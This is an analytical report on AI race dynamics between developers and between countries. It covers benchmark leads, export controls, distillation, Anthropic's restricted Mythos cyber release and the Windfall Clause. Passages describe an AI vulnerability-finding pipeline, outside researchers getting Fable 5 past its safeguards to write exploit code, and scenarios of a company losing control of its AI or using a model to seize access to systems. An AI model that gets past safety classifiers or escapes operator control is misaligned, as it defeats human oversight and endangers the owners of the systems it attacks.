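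The follower can also never overtake the leader in RAND's equations. All the links between the gaps are positive, so the gaps can shrink towards zero but never become negative. In the model, Britain's lead over the United States would therefore have ended in a tie. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of an AI race, starts the follower six months behind and separates the follower's own research from what it learns from the leader. If that research is good enough, the follower can take the lead, after which it has nothing more to copy. Allowing for overtaking, or for an unexpected breakthrough by either side, would make the outcome less predictable and a lead less durable.

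Trade could widen or narrow the gap between leader and follower. A follower that buys AI services from the leader becomes richer, which narrows the income gap, but it may then put less effort into developing its own AI. Migration would more likely widen the gap, because skilled people might move to the richer bloc. If a few companies dominate AI, they might charge the follower high prices and bring the profits home, though high prices would also slow the spread of AI in the leader's own economy.

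Alliances are a larger omission, since the model has only two blocs. Weaker countries might pool their money and hardware against the leader, as Tlaxcala and other towns joined Cortés against the Aztecs, and this would push towards convergence. They might also join the leader to share its gains, which would push towards divergence. The leader might need such allies for their chipmaking equipment.

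Institutions could slow the leader. People who lose their jobs may vote for limits on AI, and regulators may delay its use in hospitals or courts. But a government that feared falling behind could instead remove regulations or direct far more money into data centres. The follower's government could do these things too. Overall, domestic resistance seems more likely to slow divergence, because the leader has more AI to deploy and so more disruption to deal with.

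Rivals could also use force or theft. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game in which cooperation would give both countries the most growth, but each ends up sabotaging the other. Sabotage would shrink or widen the lead depending on whether the leader was the target or the saboteur. Theft could close much of the technology gap overnight instead of over several years, but it would do little to close a gap in hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the thief must also be good at using and improving what it has stolen.

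Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI does what its operators want. If the leader lost control of its AI, the follower would probably gain little, and we could no longer judge who held power by comparing the two blocs' incomes. Forethought expects self-improving AI to advance faster relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond. The assumption that the leader stays in control of its AI is therefore probably least safe in the runs where the leader pulls ahead fastest.

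## Leads among AI developers and countries, 2023 to 2026

RAND's results depend heavily on how fast a follower catches up, which Sytsma partly had to guess. The AI race since 2023 provides some data on this. Individual models have rarely stayed in first place for more than three months, but all of the leading models have been American.

### How long the leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmark tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models led the index between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

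The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but some of the changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and o1 replaced it 96 days later, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any improvement, however small. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 153.7 to 153.5, although the margin of error for each score spans about ten points. Seven weeks therefore underestimates how long a company stays ahead.

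Open-weight models follow the leaders fairly closely. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch's method is generous to open models because it treats one as level with an older leader unless the leader was significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, slightly higher than GPT-5 Pro, which had lost first place on 18 November 2025. By this stricter test, Moonshot was five months behind.

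The true gap is probably larger. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also do not always release their best models.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the gap at two to three months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that the model ranked second on one overall index and third on another. Ten weeks earlier, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put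 China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The rankings and Amodei's estimate could both be right, since a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and still be worse at cyberattacks.

The American lead has lasted more than three years, much longer than any single company's lead. Hanson describes a similar pattern in the industrial revolution, when a group of closely connected countries pulled ahead together but none got far ahead of the others.

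### What a benchmark lead says about power

Epoch AI set the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 165 is not 10 per cent more capable than GPT-5. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In early 2026, open models were on average 8 points behind the leading closed models. If the relationship still held, the closed models could do tasks about three times as long.

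The index also does not measure deployment, which depends on how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run. A model that was excellent at designing weapons and poor at everything else could get a low score. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat model capabilities as decisive and pay so little attention to manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. The history of top scores on the index is good evidence that competitors can soon match a published model, but weak evidence about what a country could do with a model a few months ahead of its rival's.

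### How followers catch up

AI developers that trail the leaders usually have much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how such companies might compensate for having less.

Companies with fewer chips can try to invent more efficient algorithms. DeepSeek has devised several, and a shortage of chips gives a company good reason to take risks on ideas that might save computing power. But the leaders also have strong researchers, and they have enough chips to run more experiments, which use most of an AI company's computing power. Some innovations also save a larger share of computing power in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ideas, including the first reasoning models, which work through a problem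 at length before answering.

Followers can also copy leaders by reading published papers, reconstructing methods from what a company reveals about its product, and hiring its former employees. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy too, especially when followers publish their work. Researchers move in both directions, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Even a follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day it came out might need three months to train its own.

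A third method is *distillation*, in which a company has a stronger model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) this way, whereas about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to another model. Distillation works less well when the new model is very small, and the company still has to do its own trial-and-error training to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

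Epoch's author guesses that distillation could reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The author also doubts that the other methods help followers much more than leaders. This fits the record, since followers have stayed within months of the frontier without taking the lead.

Companies can also release their models' weights openly, and some have changed their policy on this. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without open weights. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. How fast the technology spreads therefore depends partly on company decisions that can change with the next model.

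### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the o1 series, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, about four months later. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If the guess is right, DeepSeek needed about a tenth of the computing power to get close to a model whose methods OpenAI had not published.

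DeepSeek then helped other models catch up by using R1's outputs to train versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch reports these versions' scores on a mathematics competition for school students (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
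| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but about a third lower on GPQA. A follower can therefore acquire one narrow skill much more cheaply than general capability.

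R1 did not put China ahead, because o1 led the index when R1 came out and stayed first until late March 2025. R1 also cost more than many people believed. The often-quoted figure of just over $5 million covers a single training run of V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, and leaves out the research into how to build it. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reply that anyone can now repeat the run for about that price, since DeepSeek has done the research. They are right that this matters to a follower, but a company trying to take the lead would still have to pay for its own research.

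Chips still mattered to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*.

The open models of 2026 may be a stronger sign of diffusion than R1 was. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but businesses do seem to have more use for the newer models. Interconnects adds that Moonshot built K3 mainly by applying standard methods well at a larger scale, and that distillation from American models contributed little if anything. If so, blocking distillation would not have stopped Moonshot from building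 K3.

### Who gets the money

A given level of AI ability quickly becomes cheap. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, which it released less than four months later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Customers who are content with last year's ability therefore get much of the benefit of AI progress.

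So far, rapid imitation has not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from earning large and fast-growing revenues, though both were still spending heavily on research and growth. OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025 and was earning at a rate of over $25 billion a year by March 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual rate above $65 billion by August. But the best models are still expensive, and some customers are looking for alternatives. The chief executive of one software company told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models cost too much. Another executive said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

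Much of the money goes to data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies made $156.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026 and are on course for $770 billion in the full year. Epoch's researchers estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If that continues, the owners of the chips could charge more for them, even while competition keeps AI developers' profits low.

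### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering one more question costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company gains customers. A company with more users also collects more data, which might improve its model and attract still more users. If both effects were strong, a small early lead could become impossible to challenge.

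Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are modest compared with the size of the market. They cite estimates of about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models, against revenue of over $10 billion. Several companies could pay that much and still make money. But fixed costs also include experiments, and Epoch considers research costs the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. Including research costs would make the comparison fairer, and the market would look harder to enter.

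Goldstein and Salib have a better argument about companies that follow closely behind the leaders. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of fixed quality halves every eight months, and they draw a comparison with railways. If the cost of laying track had fallen as fast, a rival that waited four years could have built the same line for a sixty-fourth of the price.

Returns to computing power also diminish. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by 11 per cent, halving the error takes about a million times as much. A model trained with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only 12 per cent higher. Many customers would accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price. DeepSeek's V3 came out less than two years after GPT-4 and outperformed it, at about a twentieth of the reported training cost.

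Goldstein and Salib argue that user data has become less important because developers now improve their models mostly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method depends more on well-designed problems and practice environments than on records of conversations. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. User data could become important again if AI has to learn practical work, such as an electrician's job, by directing people who do it.

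But users also bring in revenue, which developers can spend on chips. In RAND's model, this can make a lead grow even if user data is worthless. Goldstein and Salib consider only the market for AI models, not chips or cloud computing. They accept that a firm elsewhere in the supply chain might take most of the gains, and mention that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC have large market shares.

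Goldstein and Salib's conclusion about prices also doesn't settle who would have power. In one scenario they find plausible, the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition keeps their profit margins at 1 per cent, so together they make $400 billion, less than a thousandth of world output. Nearly all the gain goes to other people. Yet the four companies have automated about 6 per cent of the world economy, and Goldstein and Salib themselves describe them as immensely powerful. A company with tiny profits could still decide what its AIs will do and for whom. If a rival released an equally good model six months later, customers would benefit, but someone might already have used the first model to overthrow a government.

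### Computing power and the chip controls

Computing power spreads much more slowly than algorithms do, because nobody can memorise a modern chip factory well enough to build one, as Samuel Slater could with a cotton mill.

In October 2022, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make some of the essential machines, and both countries introduced their own restrictions in 2023. Together, the allies could hold back Chinese chipmaking in a way the United States could not alone.

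In May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, about five times China's 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Transformer puts the American advantage at about tenfold and links it to a lead of about seven months in models. These estimates are rough, and more chips do not guarantee a better model. China is much stronger in talent. It trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, although many go to work in the United States.

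The allied restrictions have not been steady. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a much better chip than the controls had allowed, if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. In September 2026 the decision on how far to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking technology was still pending, according to *Sharper* (2026), a publication of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

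Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them in data centres abroad. Anthropic wants governments to close these gaps. In a May 2026 policy paper, it argued that stricter controls and faster adoption of AI at home could give democracies a lead of one to two years by 2028, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict. But it is not alone in arguing that computing power is China's main shortage, as DeepSeek's chief executive has said much the same.

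An Epoch author doubts that the gap between American and Chinese models will narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, and China cannot quickly replace the chips that export controls prevent it from buying. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening. Over a longer period China might catch up in chipmaking, and the controls give it a stronger reason to try, as Britain's ban on exporting machinery did for its rivals. The controls can therefore prolong a lead, perhaps by years, but are unlikely to make it permanent by themselves.

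### How better AI might shift power between states

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, examines how the United States or China could gain or lose power as AI approaches human level. Stokes argues that the first country to build such AI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into growth, political influence and military strength. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) lists the five channels he describes:

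- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- the risk of losing control of the AI
- wider political consequences

The country with the best model might not gain most through all of these. Growth depends on factories and energy as well as software. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined, according to the Cipher Brief article. It could get more production out of a slightly worse model, much as the United States overtook Britain and stayed ahead of Germany by spreading other people's inventions more widely. Cheap open models might also give Chinese companies more influence abroad. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times and built more than 180,000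 other models from them, although downloads are a weak measure of how much people use a model.

A short lead could matter most militarily, if it produced a weapon that rivals could not counter in time, but the weapon would still have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Losing control of AI, however, could take power away from the leader, and a country that rushed to preserve a lead of a few months would make that more likely.

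Stokes also questions whether both governments are racing towards the same goal. He says China has no formal national target to build human-level AI, although its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it and some Chinese companies name it as a long-term aim. China invests heavily in AI for robots, which some researchers think could lead to general intelligence by another route.

The AI race is harder to monitor because chips, data centres and skilled engineers all have ordinary civilian uses. Finding them does not reveal a secret project in the way that finding a uranium enrichment plant might. If American intelligence concluded that China was about to succeed first, Stokes lists possible responses ranging from diplomacy and faster American development to spying, cyber operations and, most dangerously, military force. An error about who was ahead, or by how much, could therefore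 do serious harm. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, adds that private companies hold most of the best knowledge of what the models can do, so governments need them as partners.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Past leads may be a poor guide to future ones if AI starts doing much of the research, and there are signs that it has begun to help. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed code that Epoch AI classes as very high effort on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier.

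This is a large change, but it covers one software project, and writing code faster doesn't necessarily lead to better ways to train a model. Developers still need computing power to test their ideas. An April 2026 Epoch article described the gains from using AI in AI research as perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and predicted that this would change within a few years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found that AI's gains to research productivity are so far too small for a self-sustaining loop, but they could still matter in a race between developers. The paper roughly estimates that each additional point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by 9 per cent. If that is right and the gains compound, a developer using a model 8 points better than its rival's would be about twice as productive at research.

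So far, followers have been able to avoid most of that disadvantage by renting the leaders' models. There is little sign yet that having a lead helps a developer extend it. The lag of open-weight models has grown by only about a month, and that growth could have other causes, such as the shortage of chips in China. But the leaders have been selling models that are close to their best, and they might stop if those models became more valuable for research than for sale. Followers would then lose a research tool and a source of training data, and the public index would no longer show how far behind they were.

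## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. For at least a few weeks, Anthropic seemed to have a dangerous capability that nobody else had. The case is small, but it shows how a leading AI company, its rivals and its government behaved in that situation.

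### What Anthropic claimed

In many cyberattacks, the attacker first finds a *vulnerability*, a mistake that makes a program unsafe, and then writes an *exploit*, code that uses the mistake to crash the machine, steal data or take control. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at both tasks. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

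*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, and ran the program to check. To save money, Anthropic had Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, then started separate copies on the most promising files. A final copy threw out flaws that were real but trivial.

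A thousand of these runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has confirmed receiving. An attacker could send a false confirmation with a starting number about two billion away from the real ones. The arithmetic then overflowed, and OpenBSD treated the number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

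The improvement at writing exploits was larger. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, other companies' models would probably gain the same ability as they got better at coding.

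Outsiders could not check most of these claims in April. Software makers had yet to fix over 99 per cent of the flaws, so Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings, to let it prove later that it had them. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make its model sound powerful.

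### Who received access

Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the most important software before similar models became widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues were most worried about the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack (*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Carlini and colleagues expected such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated testing tools had, but thought attackers might benefit first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had planned the release for February and held back wider access for four months to build safeguards, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

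The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all of them American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. They were to use the model for defence and share what they learned where possible. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

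The partners could send requests to Mythos Preview, but they did not receive the model itself. Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI, could use it to repair its own software without learning how to build such a model. Anthropic thus shared the model's benefits while keeping control of the technology. That control may not have been complete, since Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that Anthropic was soon investigating possible unauthorised access.

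### How far ahead it was

The best-known outside test came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In a simulated company network, an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network. The Institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

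The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The Institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, unlike Mythos Preview.

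In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. It also finished a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which no other model had completed. The difference between 6 and 3 is weak evidence by itself that the newer version is more capable, because two equally good models that each finished a little under half of their attempts would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

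Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits. It finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). By this measure, OpenAI was roughly four months of normal progress behind Anthropic. Some comparisons had scored the two models as equal, either because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or because both models were close to the maximum score.

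Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations recorded was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but these organisations were also spending much more on looking. In curl, a heavily tested program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview's lead was therefore probably several months in writing exploits, but may have been small in finding flaws.

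Open-weight models were further behind. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best Chinese ones trailed by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. An attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

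If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. But the Institute compared the Chinese models with models released before Mythos Preview, and it warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump. It also warned against using the results to draw conclusions about capabilities other than cyber. A later British and American test supports this caution. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attacks. Kimi K3 also helped with exploits without refusing. Once an open-weight model catches up, its developer will not be able to choose who gets the capability or withdraw it from anyone who has downloaded the model.

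### Who was safer as a result

An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Firefox users benefited without having access to Mythos Preview.

Defenders outside the programme benefited more slowly. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which many companies use in their own products, and by the model's estimate they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14 per cent). The usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had only recently begun, but some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked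 Anthropic to slow down.

Finding flaws had become much easier, but fixing them still took human effort. A fix protects only people who install it, and it can put slower users at greater risk, because attackers can study what has changed, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can turn a known flaw into an exploit. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some of the participants later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July. Anthropic did not publish how severe they were or how many had been fixed.

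Anthropic gained some bargaining power with the American government. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Defense Department called the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had wanted to bar the military from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By mid-April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), some agencies were trying to get Mythos anyway. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let them.

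### The government decides who can use it

In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House objected on grounds of security and limited computing power. According to Futurism, one concern was that other customers might leave too little computing power for the government's own use. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

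On 2 June, after several weeks of discussions with the government and others, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems which block requests that might help an attacker. This let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities to everyone and restrict the most dangerous ones.

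On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not affect Anthropic's older models.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its product, but if its tests were right, the order withheld very little from attackers.

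On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to GovConWire. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and institutions, though it was unclear how the government would choose them. The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went only to American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models and a significant amount of computing power.

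In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman expected a government to take over any firm that made a decisive breakthrough in AI. The American government did not take over Anthropic, but it was able to shut off the company's best models within hours by sending a letter. Anthropic had chosen the first partners in April, but by the end of June it needed government approval for who could use its newest model.

Restricted releases continued, and access gradually widened. Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers* notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview around the time of the partial clearance. In October, Anthropic let security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its latest models. On 1 December, it announced Mythos 5.2 for approved American public-sector teams, on a version of Amazon's cloud built for government work.

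Foreign governments had less control over when they got access. India's finance minister was telling banks in April to protect themselves against Mythos, but the country's cybersecurity agency did not get the model until around November, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Even then, the agency tested it on small datasets because it did not want to send sensitive information to a model on someone else's servers.

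### A short lead can still matter

The market argument explains much of this. OpenAI was selling a comparable product within weeks, and it did not need Anthropic's permission to build one. Anthropic also gave other companies, including a direct competitor, access to its model, and their customers received safer software. Nothing that happened in the spring of 2026 suggests that Anthropic could have kept its rivals out of the market for years.

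Anthropic, not the market, decided who would be protected first. It chose about 50 organisations, and everyone else had to wait for a patch, an invitation or a rival's model. The early sharing depended on what Anthropic wanted to do with its lead. Competition limited how long that choice mattered, but a few months can be enough to do a great deal of harm by exploiting unpatched software.

A company that wanted power could have kept the model secret. In early April Anthropic knew of thousands of serious flaws, nearly all unpatched. It could have broken into as many important systems as possible and tried to keep that access after its rivals caught up. This might well have failed, because real networks have defenders and other companies' models would soon have found many of the same flaws. Since Anthropic did not try, the case provides little evidence about whether a lead of this size can be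 turned into lasting power.

The American government may have tried to use the model against others on a smaller scale. The Indian Express cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, to help it use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". The results of such operations would normally be secret. If the report is right, the government had a use for Anthropic's lead that the company's other partners did not, and it could also restrict who else had the model.

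## Promises to share the profits of advanced AI

Anthropic decided who would benefit first from Mythos Preview. A company that earned a large share of the world's income from AI could similarly decide who benefits from its money, unless it had already promised to share some of it or a government could force it to.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached roughly 1 per cent of world output in a year. Like an income tax, the contract would apply a higher rate to each successive slice of profit.

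| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion (0.1 per cent of world output), 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. The small payments at the 1 per cent rate are meant partly to test the system and to make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

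A company might sign because the promise costs little at first. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year, they estimate the expected cost at about $650 million. This is roughly 60 per cent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about its social aims, and governments might be less likely to seize its assets.

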